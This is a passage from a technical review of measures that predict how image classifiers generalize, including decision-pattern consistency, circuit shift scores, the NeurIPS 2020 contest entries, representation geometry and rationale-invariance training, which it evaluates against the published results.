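Artificial damage and coloured digits are easy to control, but they differ from the changes in images that occur in practice. The four PACS domains, which range from photographs to sketches, are closer to real conditions. *Abduction-Deduction Entanglement* (2026) trained networks on three domains and tested them on the fourth. The risk, a measure of average error, stayed between 0.02 and 0.05 on the training domains but ranged from about 0.02 to 0.34 on the unseen one.

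Most of this variation depended on which domain was unseen. The risk was about 0.03 for photographs, slightly lower than on the training domains, and about 0.15 to 0.30 for sketches. So a new domain can leave performance intact, as Deng and colleagues propose for STL-10. PACS would therefore be a good test of DPS, because the spectrum should barely move for photographs but move a lot for sketches. No one seems to have tested DPS yet on PACS, the natural shifts in the WILDS benchmark, or the shifted versions of ImageNet.

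The nearest substitute is the Circuit Shift Score from *Inside-Out*, which compares a transformer's circuits on two sets of images. It is meant for monitoring a model after deployment, when labels are scarce. A published summary of *Inside-Out* reports that the score correlated with performance 34.1% better on average than existing measures did.

Banerjee and colleagues, who propose a rival score, retested the Circuit Shift Score on three benchmarks with natural changes of style. The next table gives the rank correlation of the Circuit Shift Score and two simpler measures with accuracy in the unseen domain. Source accuracy is accuracy on held-back images from the training domains. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how different the features of the old and new images are, whether or not the difference affects the prediction.

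| Benchmark | Classes | Circuit Shift Score | Source accuracy | MMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 7 | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Office-Home | 65 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.27 |
| DomainNet | 345 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.23 |

The weak results for MMD fit the idea of benign drift, in which features change a lot with little effect on the decision. The Circuit Shift Score does far better, so changes in the parts of a network that produce its predictions are associated with accuracy on natural domains. But its lead over plain source accuracy is 0.25 on PACS and only 0.08 on DomainNet. The comparison is also uneven, because the Circuit Shift Score figures cover only vision transformers, while the others cover several architectures.

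The Circuit Shift Score ranks networks better than it predicts their accuracy. Its average error was 2.09 percentage points on PACS but 9.97 on DomainNet, where source accuracy gave an error of only 5.27. This matters for DPS because Deng and colleagues claim that the gap grows in proportion to the shift, and a correct ranking would not be enough to show that. Banerjee and colleagues also point out that the Circuit Shift Score needs calibration images that cover the kinds of shift it will be used on.

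A second experiment was similar to the series with snow, blur and low contrast, but varied the style of the images. An image generator produced pictures that changed gradually from art paintings to photographs while the object and its pose stayed the same. The researchers trained four types of network on each intermediate style and compared each network's circuits with those of a network trained on paintings. The circuits became steadily less similar as the style moved away from painting, for all four network types and for three ways of comparing circuits.

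That series is cleaner than three hand-picked kinds of damage because only one property changes. However, each style had its own newly trained networks, so the experiment shows that networks learn different circuits from different styles. It does not show whether a single network uses evidence differently when it is given images in a new style, which is the question DPS concerns. The experiment also compares circuits with the degree of style change, not with a loss of accuracy.

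In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) kept the network fixed and tested whether the channels that support a class on ImageNet still support it on shifted images. They first tried to remove channels that appeared in a circuit only because of the particular images used to find it. They deleted images at random many times, searched for the circuit again each time, and kept only the channels that appeared consistently. For "African crocodile", this removed a channel that responded to birds but kept one that responded to teeth.

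They tested the remaining circuits in ResNets and a vision transformer on four shifted collections, including ImageNet-C, which applies the same kinds of damage as CIFAR-10-C to ImageNet photographs. The circuits were up to 56% more accurate than ordinary ones and used up to 41% fewer channels. These best-case figures measure how well a reduced network performs, not how far a pattern moves. Still, they suggest that DPS might give a clearer signal in a new domain if its reference were limited to consistently important channels, since part of a class-mean pattern may reflect chance features of the training images.

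Consistent decision patterns in training do not always indicate robustness, though. *Drift Happens* (2026) studied image classifiers on portraits from different periods. When the training period ended in 1970 instead of 1950, a convolutional network's attribution narrowed from the cheeks and mouth to two compact spots at the eyes. A simpler network without convolutions spread its attribution over the whole picture in both cases. *Drift Happens* concludes that the precise features of the convolutional networks are the most specific to their period and the most exposed to later change. This is an interpretation of heat maps, but there is a real risk that a network has nearly identical decision patterns across its training images and still depends on a detail that disappears in the next domain.

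In *Cross-Dataset Generalization of Bangladeshi Rice Leaf Disease Classifiers*, Paul (2026) trained three kinds of convolutional network on one collection of leaf photographs and tested them on another. The average F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was 0.719 within a collection and 0.436 between collections. Paul then used Grad-CAM to check whether wrong predictions relied more on the edges of the picture, which usually show background. Reliance on the edges averaged 0.765 for wrong predictions and 0.875 for correct ones, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.46).

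This is weak evidence against attribution in general, because Paul examined only six correct and six wrong predictions. With so few, the statistical test reaches the usual 5% level only if at least 31 of the 36 possible pairs of a correct and a wrong prediction differ in the same direction. The test also measured only where in the picture the evidence was, not which features supplied it. A diseased spot and a patch of soil could both lie near the centre of the photograph but activate different channels.

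Another of Paul's experiments gives some reason to expect such a difference. Blacking out everything except the leaf raised the average F1 score between collections by 0.066, although this too fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06). If the background did cause some of the errors, the channels that respond to it should contribute unusual amounts to the class scores of the misclassified images. Comparing decision patterns from before and after blacking out the background would test this.

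## Do other measures of internal consistency predict generalization?

Deng and colleagues correlated DPS with the gap across the test images of one network at a time. Engineers more often need to choose among many networks, such as fifty trained on the same photographs with different settings. An internal measure can help them choose only if it ranks the networks correctly. This is harder than ranking images within one network, partly because each network has its own channels and feature scale. No one seems to have ranked a large collection of networks by DPS, but researchers have tried several related measures.

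### The 2020 contest

The NeurIPS machine-learning conference hosted a contest in 2020 called Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning. According to *Input margins can predict generalization too* (Mouton, Theunissen and Davel, 2023), the organizers supplied 550 trained image classifiers in eight tasks. The networks in each task were trained on the same dataset with different settings. Contestants received the weights and the training images, but no test images, and had to rank the networks in each task by their generalization gap. They could tune their methods on four of the tasks and were judged by their average score on the other four, which the organizers kept hidden. Every network had a training loss close to zero, so ranking by gap was practically the same as ranking by test accuracy.

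The organizers scored each ranking by conditional mutual information, a method from Jiang and colleagues' comparison of over 40 measures. It quantifies how much knowing which of two networks scores higher on a measure helps predict which has the larger generalization gap, given some of their training settings. Accounting for these settings guards against accidental correlations, such as those due to depth alone.

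A simple case gives a sense of the scale. Suppose that either network in a pair is equally likely to have the larger gap, and that a measure orders a share q of the pairs correctly. Its score is then

100 × [1 + q log₂ q + (1 − q) log₂ (1 − q)]

This score is 0 for a measure that is right half the time, 19 for one that is right 75% of the time and 53 for one that is right 90% of the time. A measure that is always wrong scores 100, like a perfect one, because we could reverse its ranking.

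### The winning entry

Natekar and Sharma (2020), in *Representation Based Complexity Measures for Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning*, describe the entry that won. They reasoned that a network should generalize well if it gives similar features to images of the same class and different features to images of different classes. To measure this, they used the Davies-Bouldin index, a standard measure of how well data fall into clusters. With S_i for the typical distance of a class's images from the class average, M_ij for the distance between the averages of two classes, and K for the number of classes, the index is

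DB = (1/K) Σ_i max_{j≠i} (S_i + S_j) / M_ij

For each class, the formula finds the other class that is hardest to separate from it. A low index means the classes are tight and well separated. The next table shows two invented networks, each with a single feature and two training images per class.

| Network | Dogs | Cats | Trucks | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 and 5 | 9 and 11 | 21 and 23 | 0.28 |
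| B | 1 and 7 | 9 and 11 | 21 and 23 | 0.52 |

In network A, every image is 1 away from its class average, and the dog and cat averages are 6 apart, so dogs and cats each get (1 + 1)/6 = 0.33. The trucks are closest to the cats, 12 away, so they get 2/12 = 0.17. The index is the average of the three values, 0.28. In network B, the dogs are 3 away from their average, which raises the value for dogs and cats to 0.67 and the index to 0.52.

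Multiplying every feature by ten would multiply both the scatter and the distances by ten, so the index wouldn't change. Natekar and Sharma chose a ratio for this reason, since plain distances aren't comparable between networks of different shapes. They also found that averaging over all the other classes worked better on most tasks than using only the closest one.

The Davies-Bouldin index describes the same two properties as Deng and colleagues' measures of similarity within and between classes. However, it does not weight activations by their effect on a class, and it needs only training images. It can therefore predict the gap without a test set, whereas calculating DPS requires labelled test images, and anyone who has those can measure the gap directly.

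The second part of Natekar and Sharma's entry adapted mixup, a training method that blends pairs of images and their labels. They instead blended images after training, in equal parts and only within a class, and counted how often the network misclassified the result. A blend of two dogs, for example, should still be classified as a dog. They avoided blends of different classes because a network that never saw such blends in training will probably classify them badly, however well it generalizes. Within-class blends can also expose wrong training labels, because a network that has memorized a cat under the label "dog" will probably misclassify a blend of that cat with a real dog.

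Their final measure was the product of the index and the error rate on blends. They also submitted two measures of margin, the approximate distance an image's features would have to move to change the prediction. One used blended images and the other used augmented images, which were flipped, zoomed or changed in contrast. The SVHN dataset in the next table contains photographs of house numbers.

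| Task | Index × blend error | Margin, augmented images | Margin, blends |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.00 | 5.73 | 1.11 |
| SVHN | 32.05 | 44.60 | 47.33 |
| Task 4 | 31.79 | 47.22 | 43.22 |
| Task 5 | 15.92 | 22.82 | 34.57 |
| Average, tuning tasks | 19.94 | 30.09 | 31.56 |
| Task 6 | 43.99 | 8.67 | 11.46 |
| Task 7 | 12.59 | 11.97 | 21.98 |
| Task 8 | 9.24 | 1.28 | 1.48 |
| Task 9 | 25.86 | 15.25 | 20.78 |
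| Average, hidden tasks | 22.92 | 9.29 | 13.93 |

The winning measure scored worst of the three on the tuning tasks but best on the hidden ones. Someone choosing by tuning score would have picked a margin measure and done much worse on the hidden tasks. The ranking of measures evidently depends a great deal on which networks are used to test them. The winning average of 22.92 is also modest, equivalent to ordering about 77% of the pairs correctly in the simple case above.

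It is also unclear how much of the success came from consistent features. Natekar and Sharma score the index and the error on blends separately only on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. On SVHN, the index scored 7.98 and the error on blends scored 22.75, so the outputs on blended images were much more informative than the clustering of features. On CIFAR-10, the index scored 1.76 and the error on blends scored nothing.

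Those index scores come from the first layer, and they depend a lot on which layer is used. On the third-from-last layer, the index scored 25.22 on CIFAR-10 and 22.19 on SVHN. Natekar and Sharma still used the first layer in the contest because they considered it the most suitable for comparing networks with different architectures. Picking a layer after seeing the scores risks choosing one that did well by chance.

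They also suspected that the layer just before the output may form tight clusters whether or not the network generalizes. DPS uses this layer's features in networks with a linear head. If all the networks in a collection have nearly identical patterns within each class on their training images, that consistency can't be used to rank them. Only the patterns of the test images, which DPS adds, could be used for that.

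### Later work on the contest's networks

The organizers published the networks after the contest, and other researchers used them to test new measures, several of which Mouton and colleagues summarize. Schiff and colleagues disturbed the training images by increasing amounts and derived eleven measures from the resulting accuracy curves. Zhang and colleagues used image generators to create an artificial test set, and a network's accuracy on it predicted generalization very well. Mouton and colleagues note that this method is useful in practice but does not connect generalization to any property of the network.

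Mouton and colleagues measured the distance from a training image to the nearest image that the network would classify differently. The unrestricted distance failed to predict generalization on most tasks. A likely reason is that the nearest such image often differs in ways that no real picture does, for example in the border pixels of a handwritten digit, which are always black. They therefore allowed changes only along the three to eight main directions in which the training images vary. This restricted distance was highly competitive with the best earlier measures.

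The contest's runners-up also measured how well networks handle altered training images, so most of the successful methods test how the output responds to plausible changes in the input. Clustering of features contributed to the winning entry, but the good predictors don't all use it.

### Interactions between parts of an image

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Generalization Power of a DNN Using Interactive Concepts*, looked for consistency in a different place. They asked which combinations of image regions a network relies on, and whether the same combinations matter in test images. They start from the score v = log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of the correct class, and record how it changes when they hide regions by replacing them with average values. The interaction of a set S of regions is

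I(S) = Σ_{T⊆S} (−1)^{|S|−|T|} v(T)

where v(T) is the score when only the regions in T are visible, and |S| is the number of regions in S. Suppose a dog photograph has two regions that matter.

| Visible regions | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Ears | 1 |
| Muzzle | 1 |
| Ears and muzzle | 5 |

The ears and the muzzle each have an effect of 1 on their own. Their interaction is 5 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 3, the extra score the network gives only when both are visible. In every row, the effects of all the visible regions and their combinations add up to the score. Ten regions have 1,024 combinations and twenty have over a million, but Zhou and colleagues found that 80% to 95% of them had almost no effect.

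They measure recurrence by averaging the effect of each combination over a class's training images and, separately, over its test images. Keeping positive and negative effects apart, they then divide the sum of the smaller values by the sum of the larger ones. Suppose "ears and muzzle" has an average effect of 3 in training and 2 in testing, while "ears and grass" has 1 in training and −1 in testing. The smaller values add up to 2 + 0 + 0 = 2 and the larger ones to 3 + 1 + 1 = 5, so the similarity is 2/5 = 0.4.

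In this experiment's image networks (an AlexNet, a VGG-11 and a ResNet-20 trained on handwritten digits), combinations of a few regions recurred more reliably than combinations of many. Zhou and colleagues explain this by sensitivity to noise. An interaction disappears if any one of its regions does, so interactions with more regions are easier to disrupt. They prove that, for a simplified kind of interaction with random noise added to the input, the variance of the effect grows roughly exponentially with the number of regions. For example, if each region multiplies the average squared effect by 1.1 and the average effect stays at 1, the variance is 0.21 for two regions and 1.59 for ten.

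They also trained networks on digits and on CIFAR-10 with up to 30% wrong labels. The networks trained with more wrong labels had stronger interactions among many regions. This fits the earlier suggestion that label noise weakens DPS through memorization, because a combination of many regions is more likely to be specific to one image. But label noise was the only cause of poor generalization in this experiment, so the results don't show that interactions can rank networks that differ in depth, learning rate or regularization.

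Ordinary photographs also pose a problem if the regions are fixed positions, because a dog on the left and a dog on the right then share no interactions, even if the network uses the ears and muzzle of both. Centred digits largely avoid this problem, and DPS avoids it by averaging over positions.

He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, keep the image fixed and compare the original network with a second one trained on the test set. An interaction counts as generalizable if the second network also has it, with the same sign and a strength above the same threshold. They include combinations of regions in which any one is enough, such as either ear of a dog. A weakness of the method is that the second network may lack an interaction simply because it has learned less, since test sets are often much smaller than training sets. CIFAR-10, for example, has 10,000 test images and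 50,000 training images.

He et al. describe three phases of training. The network first loses many interactions that don't generalize and gains a few simple ones that do. It then learns more complex interactions, which generalize less well, and the test loss levels off. Finally, it adds mostly complex interactions that rarely generalize to new images, and the gap between training and test loss widens.

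They conclude that learning complex interactions directly causes the gap. The evidence doesn't support a claim this strong, because the gap and the number of these interactions both grow as training continues. Part of the link also follows from how the loss is defined. The interactions add up to v, and the loss on an image equals log(1 + e^(−v)), so together they completely determine the loss. DPS is less closely tied to the loss.

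### Agreement between separately trained networks

Training the same network twice gives two different sets of weights, because the starting weights and the order of the images are random. *Inconsistency, Instability, and Generalization Gap of Deep Neural Network Training* (Johnson and Zhang, 2023) studies how much the outputs of such networks differ. Inconsistency is the average difference between the outputs of networks trained on the same images. Instability is how much the outputs, averaged over many networks, change when the training images change.

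They measure the difference between two outputs p and q by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p log(p/q), summed over the classes. Suppose there are only two classes, and one network gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 while another gives it 0.6. The divergence is 0.23, even though both networks predict "dog". If the probabilities are 0.55 and 0.45, the predictions differ, but the divergence is only 0.02. Counting differing predictions would instead rate the second pair as more different than the first.

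For a loss between zero and one, Johnson and Zhang prove an upper limit on the expected gap:

gap ≤ 2γ √(D I / n)

D is the sum of inconsistency and instability, n is the number of training images, γ depends on how steeply the loss changes with the probabilities, and I measures how much the weights depend on the particular training images. This form of the limit applies when I is at most nγ²D. There is no practical way to estimate I for a large network, and more randomness in training tends to lower I while raising D. The theory therefore can't guarantee that D alone will rank training methods by their gap.

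To find out when it does, Johnson and Zhang trained 32 networks for each combination of settings on the CIFAR datasets, eight on each of four separate sets of 4,000 images. With a constant learning rate, D ranked the settings well only if they shared that learning rate. A higher rate makes the weights fluctuate more at the end of training, which increased the inconsistency without a matching increase in the gap. The correlation held much more widely when these fluctuations were reduced, either by lowering the learning rate towards zero or by averaging the weights over the last steps. On CIFAR-10, it then held across different architectures, batch sizes, amounts of regularization and data augmentation methods. Inconsistency alone predicted the gap almost as well as D, and measuring it requires only one training set.

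This is a broader test than any DPS has had, but inconsistency ranks training methods, not individual networks. Two networks trained with the same settings have the same inconsistency by definition, so it can't help choose between them. It also doesn't measure how networks reach their predictions. Two networks could assign the same probability that an image shows a dog, although one relied on the ears and the other on the muzzle. Comparing their decision patterns directly wouldn't settle this, because channel 12 in one network has no particular connection to channel 12 in the other.

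### Graphs of neighbouring images

Under a domain shift, the test images look different from the training images. Hazratian and Zia (2026), in *Representation Geometry as a Diagnostic for Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, tried to predict accuracy on such images from features of ordinary CIFAR-10 images alone. They trained a ResNet-18 and saved copies of the network, called checkpoints, at different stages of training. For each checkpoint and class, they built a graph that connects two images if each is among the other's k nearest neighbours in feature space.

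They measured two properties of these graphs. Their torsion measure is the logarithm of the product of the nonzero eigenvalues of the graph's normalized Laplacian, a matrix that describes how the images are connected. It tends to be higher when there are many routes between images. For three images in a chain, the eigenvalues are 0, 1 and 2, so the measure is log 2, or 0.69. If the two ends are also connected, the eigenvalues become 0, 1.5 and 1.5, and the measure rises to log 2.25, or 0.81.

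The other property, Ollivier–Ricci curvature, shows whether connected images have similar neighbours. It is

κ = 1 − W/d

where d is the distance between two connected images and W is the average distance we would have to move the neighbours of one to turn them into the neighbours of the other. If d is 1 and W is 0.6, the curvature is 0.4. If W is 1.5, it is −0.5.

Hazratian and Zia expected robust checkpoints to have low torsion and high curvature. The rank correlations with accuracy on shifted images have the expected signs, but simpler measures predicted this accuracy at least as well.

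| Measure | Rank correlation with shifted accuracy |
|---|---|
| Torsion | −0.88 |
| Curvature | +0.68 |
| Feature norm (length of the feature vectors) | −0.91 |
| Anisotropy (how unevenly features spread over directions) | +0.93 |

These results contradict Hazratian and Zia's conclusion that the graph measures capture something that norm-based measures miss. If feature length ranks the checkpoints better than torsion does, there is no obvious reason to build the graphs.

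All of these correlations may largely reflect training time. Accuracy usually rises during training, and many properties of the features drift steadily in one direction. If both trends were uninterrupted, any such property would have a rank correlation of 1 or −1 with accuracy, and so would the epoch number (an epoch is one pass through the training images). The most accurate checkpoint on shifted CIFAR-10 images, at 89.75%, was from epoch 199, apparently the last. Choosing by torsion would select this checkpoint, but so would always choosing the last one. Choosing by curvature would select epoch 60, which had an accuracy of 71.25%.

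Tiny-ImageNet-C, a set of damaged images from other classes, is more interesting because the best checkpoint was from epoch 40. Choosing by torsion gave epoch 20 and choosing by curvature gave epoch 60, and both checkpoints were within 0.6 percentage points of the best accuracy, 33.01%. This would be less impressive if accuracy varied little between checkpoints, and Hazratian and Zia don't compare their choices with a random one.

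When controls broke up the graphs, for instance by shuffling the labels or rewiring the connections, the correlations collapsed or changed sign. This is good evidence that the measures depend on which images are neighbours. Training time could still explain the correlations, because neighbourhoods within a class also become more orderly as training continues. A direct check would compare many networks at the same epoch, or calculate a partial correlation that controls for the epoch.

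The correlations for torsion and curvature may not be directly comparable, because their published p-values suggest that the researchers calculated them on different sets of checkpoints. The p-value of a correlation depends only on the correlation's size and the number of points. For torsion, a correlation of −0.88 with a p-value of 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁵ implies about 45 checkpoints. For curvature, a correlation of 0.68 with a p-value of 8.6 × 10⁻⁴ implies about 20.

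Some torsion values also look wrong. Hazratian and Zia report values of about 499 and 1,002 for graphs with 10 and 15 neighbours. Under the formula they give, the torsion of a graph of n images can't exceed n/e, or about 0.37n. Another spectral measure in the same table implies that each graph has at most about 310 images, so torsion shouldn't exceed about 114. They may have used a different form of the Laplacian, in which case torsion could depend heavily on the number of connections.

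The link with accuracy also varied between classes. It was strong for some, including those with visually diverse images, and weaker for classes that stayed easy under the shift. An average over classes could therefore fail to show that one class's accuracy is about to drop sharply.

### Compressed classes and new classes

The measures so far imply that networks should generalize better when their representations of images in a class are alike, or at least closely connected. Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, found the opposite for transfer to new classes. They trained several types of convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with different learning rates, amounts of weight decay and random seeds. All the networks had over 99% training accuracy and 88% to 95% test accuracy. They then kept each network's features fixed,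 trained a new linear head on CIFAR-100, and compared its accuracy with the geometry of the network's representations of the original ten classes.

A simple measure of that geometry is the participation ratio. With λ_i for the variance of a class's features along each of its main directions, it is

PR = (Σ λ_i)² / Σ λ_i²

The ratio is 4²/4 = 4 if the images of a class vary equally in four directions, and 1 if they vary in only one. Chou and colleagues mainly use a related measure, the effective dimension, which gives more weight to the images that matter for separating the classes. They combine it with the effective utility, a number between 0 and 1 that is low when a network has compressed its classes without making them easier to separate.

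Networks with more compressed classes transferred worse. In a conference poster, Chou and colleagues report correlations with accuracy on the new classes, each calculated over up to 48 networks of the same type.

| Network type | Effective dimension | CIFAR-10 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| VGG | 0.79 | 0.41 |
| MobileNet | 0.94 | 0.12 |
| EfficientNetB0 | 0.68 | 0.52 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.95 | 0.45 |

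Within each row, only the training settings and the random seed vary, so differences in architecture can't produce the correlation. The settings still could, for example if a higher learning rate both compresses the classes and harms transfer in some other way.

Chou and colleagues next tested the rule on publicly available networks. PyTorch, a software library, offers two sets of ImageNet weights for each of 20 architectures, and the newer set always has the higher ImageNet accuracy. They predicted that the set with the higher effective dimension and utility would transfer better, and made no prediction if the two measures disagreed or the differences were too small. They then trained new heads on nine other datasets, including flowers, cars and skin lesions.

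The prediction was right in 92 of 126 cases (73%), while choosing the set with the higher ImageNet accuracy was right in 37.22%. The second figure probably covers all 20 architectures, not just the 14 in the published table, because it matches 67 of 180 cases. Based on the published accuracies, choosing by ImageNet accuracy was right in about a third of the same 126 cases.

However, a much tougher baseline is to always choose the older weights, without measuring anything. The older weights transferred better in 85 of the 126 cases (67%), so this rule would have been right in only seven fewer cases than the markers. The markers also favoured the older weights for 13 of the 14 architectures. The difference comes entirely from the remaining architecture, a Wide ResNet, for which the markers correctly favoured the newer weights.

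The cases also aren't independent, because eight of the 14 architectures are RegNets, a single family of networks. In the three vision transformers, the markers were right in only 12 of 27 cases, so the rule may depend on the type of network, or on what changed between the older and newer training methods. Other markers and pairs of markers, including the participation ratio, were right in 62% to 76% of cases, so these results don't show that effective dimension and utility are the best choice.

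The disadvantage of compressed features can also be temporary. When Chou and colleagues retrained all the layers on the new classes instead of only the head, both sets of weights eventually reached similar accuracy, although the older weights sometimes improved faster at first.

### Why compression can help in one test and harm in another

Chou and colleagues also tested their CIFAR-10 networks on damaged versions of the CIFAR-10 images, which have the same classes. On these images, compression was not linked to poor performance. Ordinary test accuracy was the best predictor, though not a reliable one in every case. The results for the same networks differed between new classes and damaged images of the old ones, which suggests that much of the conflict with the other studies comes from the difference in task.

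An invented network with two features shows how this can happen. One feature separates dogs from cats, and the other responds to long fur.

| Network | Spaniels | Terriers | Long-haired cats | Short-haired cats | Davies-Bouldin index, dogs and cats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 2 | 10, 0 | 0, 2 | 0, 0 | 0.2 |
| B | 10, 1 | 10, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0 |

Networks A and B both separate dogs from cats perfectly. B scores better on the Davies-Bouldin index because all of its dogs have identical features. But a new head can tell spaniels from terriers using A's features and can only guess using B's, because compression removed the difference between the breeds, which wasn't needed to tell dogs from cats.

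Training on more classes should make this less likely, because the network needs more features to tell them apart. Galanti and colleagues argued that tight clusters can carry over to new classes if the network has trained on enough classes with enough images. Yet in Chou and colleagues' comparison, the older ImageNet weights usually transferred better, even though ImageNet has 1,000 classes.

The studies also compare different sets of networks. Hazratian and Zia followed one network from early to late training, while Chou and colleagues compared finished networks with similar accuracy. Chou and colleagues point out that an untrained network spreads the images of a class over many directions and transfers badly. Some compression is therefore part of learning, and accuracy can rise with compression during training. Among finished networks, further compression may mostly discard information.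 Torsion and curvature also describe how neighbouring images connect, not how many directions a class varies in, so a class could have both high curvature and high dimension.

DPS would not distinguish networks A and B. A head trained to separate dogs from cats does not need the fur feature. If it gives that feature a weight of zero, every dog has the same decision pattern in both networks. The weighting that lets DPS ignore harmless background changes would also make it miss the one difference that determines whether the features work for spaniels and terriers.

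## Does training for consistent patterns improve accuracy on new domains?

A correlation between DPS and the generalization gap does not show that inconsistent patterns cause errors, because something else, such as a dog's ears being hidden, can affect both. An experiment that changes the patterns comes closer to showing a cause. If inconsistency causes errors, a network trained to combine evidence in the same way for every image of a class should do better on new images. Deng and colleagues only measured trained networks, but Chen and colleagues had already tried such an experiment in 2023, using a training method called rationale invariance.

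### The penalty on inconsistent contributions

The method works on the rationale of an image, the table R of its contributions to every class. With z_j for the pooled activation of channel j and W_jk for its weight towards class k, the entries are

R_jk = W_jk z_j

A ResNet18 has 512 channels in its last layer, so the table has 3,584 entries for the seven classes of PACS. The column for the correct class equals the decision pattern up to a constant factor.

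The method also needs an average table for each class. An exact average would require running all the training images through the network after every step, so Chen and colleagues keep a moving average and update it with each small batch of images:

R̄_c (new) = (1 − m) R̄_c (old) + m × (average R of the class-c images in the batch)

They chose m between 0.0001 and 0.1. At 0.01, each batch replaces 1% of the average. The network then minimizes

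cross-entropy loss + α × average of ‖R(x) − R̄_c‖²

where c is the correct class of image x, and the squared distance adds up the squared differences over all entries of the table. The weight α, between 0.001 and 0.1, sets how much consistency counts.

An invented network with two classes, "dog" and "cow", shows how this distance differs from DPS. Its ear, muzzle and grass channels have weights of 2, 1 and 0.5 for "dog" and 0, 1 and 2 for "cow".

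| Photograph | Activations | Contributions to "dog" | Contributions to "cow" | Squared distance | DPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average dog | 1.5, 1, 0 | 3, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dog on a lawn | 1.5, 1, 1 | 3, 1, 0.5 | 0, 1, 2 | 4.25 | 0.01 |
| Dog in the dark | 0.75, 0.5, 0 | 1.5, 0.5, 0 | 0, 0.5, 0 | 2.75 | 0 |

The grass hardly changes the "dog" pattern, but it adds 2 to the "cow" logit. DPS doesn't capture this increase, while the squared distance is large because it covers both classes. It also penalizes the dark photograph, whose contributions are half their usual size.

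If the weights change slowly, the squared distance is roughly

Σ_j s_j (z_j − z̄_j)², with s_j = Σ_k W_jk²

where z̄_j is the average activation of channel j in the class. Rationale invariance is therefore close to a penalty on inconsistent features that counts a channel more if it has large weights for any class. In the example, s is 4 for ears, 2 for muzzles and 4.25 for grass.

Under this formula, the penalty can also fall without the patterns becoming more alike. Halving every activation would cut every squared distance to a quarter but leave every DPS unchanged. Because confident predictions require large differences between logits, the cross-entropy loss limits this shrinkage, but it doesn't prevent it.

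### Accuracy on unseen domains

Chen and colleagues tested the method on DomainBed, a benchmark that compares many training methods under the same rules. They started from a ResNet18 pretrained on ImageNet, trained it on all but one domain of a dataset, and tested it on the remaining domain. Each method had 60 trials per unseen domain, with varying random seeds and settings. Ordinary training here minimizes the cross-entropy loss on the pooled training domains.

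| Dataset | Ordinary training (%) | Rationale invariance (%) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 79.8 | 82.8 | 3.0 |
| VLCS | 75.8 | 75.9 | 0.1 |
| OfficeHome | 60.6 | 63.3 | 2.7 |
| TerraIncognita | 38.8 | 43.7 | 4.9 |
| DomainNet | 35.3 | 36.0 | 0.7 |
| Average | 58.1 | 60.3 | 2.2 |

Over 40% of the total gain comes from TerraIncognita, a set of wildlife photographs from cameras in four locations. VLCS, which combines four older photograph collections, shows almost no gain. Still, rationale invariance was one of only five alternatives, out of 22, that did not do clearly worse than ordinary training on any dataset.

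With a larger network, ResNet50, the average rose from 62.8% to 64.2%, but the gain on TerraIncognita was only 1.3 points. *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* (2026) repeated ordinary training with a ResNet50 on the same dataset and got 49.0%, while the shared benchmark lists 46.1%. That 2.9-point difference between two runs of the baseline is more than twice the gain. Differences of this size mean little unless the same researchers run both methods under the same conditions, as Chen and colleagues did for their ResNet18 comparison.

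Improving ordinary training can also raise accuracy more than adding a consistency penalty does. *Self-Ensemble Post Learning for Noisy Domain Generalization* (2025) reports that an improved training recipe called ERM++ raised accuracy from 76.7% to 82.4% on PACS and from 60.7% to 66.3% on OfficeHome. These gains are about twice as large as those from rationale invariance, although the experimental settings differ.

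Chen and colleagues also used four datasets from the WILDS benchmark of natural shifts.

| Dataset | Images | Ordinary training (%) | Rationale invariance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | Tissue from different hospitals | 80.1 ± 3.9 | 90.6 ± 2.9 |
| FMoW | Satellite images from different regions and years | 53.1 ± 1.2 | 55.9 ± 0.3 |
| iWildCam | Animals at different camera sites | 70.5 ± 4.3 | 70.9 ± 2.8 |
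| RxRx1 | Cells from different laboratory batches | 29.9 ± 0.3 | 30.0 ± 0.3 |

The figures after ± are standard deviations over repeated runs. With ten runs of each method, the gain on Camelyon17 is too large to be due to random seeds. But results on this dataset are unusually sensitive to how researchers run the experiment. Ordinary training scores 70.3% on the public leaderboard, and Chen and colleagues' rerun of it beat that score by almost as much as rationale invariance beat the rerun.

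The gains on iWildCam and RxRx1 are within the spread. Chen and colleagues attribute the weak result on iWildCam to rare classes, since some of its 182 species have very few photographs. The average table for a rare species comes mostly from the image being compared with it, so the distance is close to zero and the penalty has almost no effect.

The moving average could also cause the opposite problem. The published pseudocode starts every average at zero, and with m = 0.01, that starting value still has about 60% of the weight after 50 updates (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605). The penalty would then pull a rare species' contributions towards zero instead of towards its typical pattern. The main text describes starting from the first batch instead, but one batch is unlikely to contain all 182 species. Neither explanation applies to VLCS, which has only five classes and over 10,000 images.

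### How much of the gain does shrinkage give?

Chen and colleagues tested which part of the method matters by replacing either the quantity they penalized or the target they pulled it towards. The last column of the table below gives each variant's gain over ordinary training as a share of the full method's gain.

| What the penalty pulls | PACS | OfficeHome | DomainNet | Average | Share of full gain |
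|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (ordinary training) | 79.8 | 60.6 | 35.3 | 58.6 | 0% |
| Features to their class mean | 81.1 | 62.6 | 35.8 | 59.8 | 59% |
| Logits to their class mean | 81.5 | 62.2 | 35.3 | 59.7 | 52% |
| Contributions to zero | 81.2 | 62.9 | 34.9 | 59.7 | 52% |
| Contributions to their initial values | 81.6 | 62.5 | 35.8 | 60.0 | 66% |
| Contributions to the batch mean | 82.0 | 62.8 | 35.0 | 59.9 | 64% |
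| Contributions to the moving class mean | 82.8 | 63.3 | 36.0 | 60.7 | 100% |

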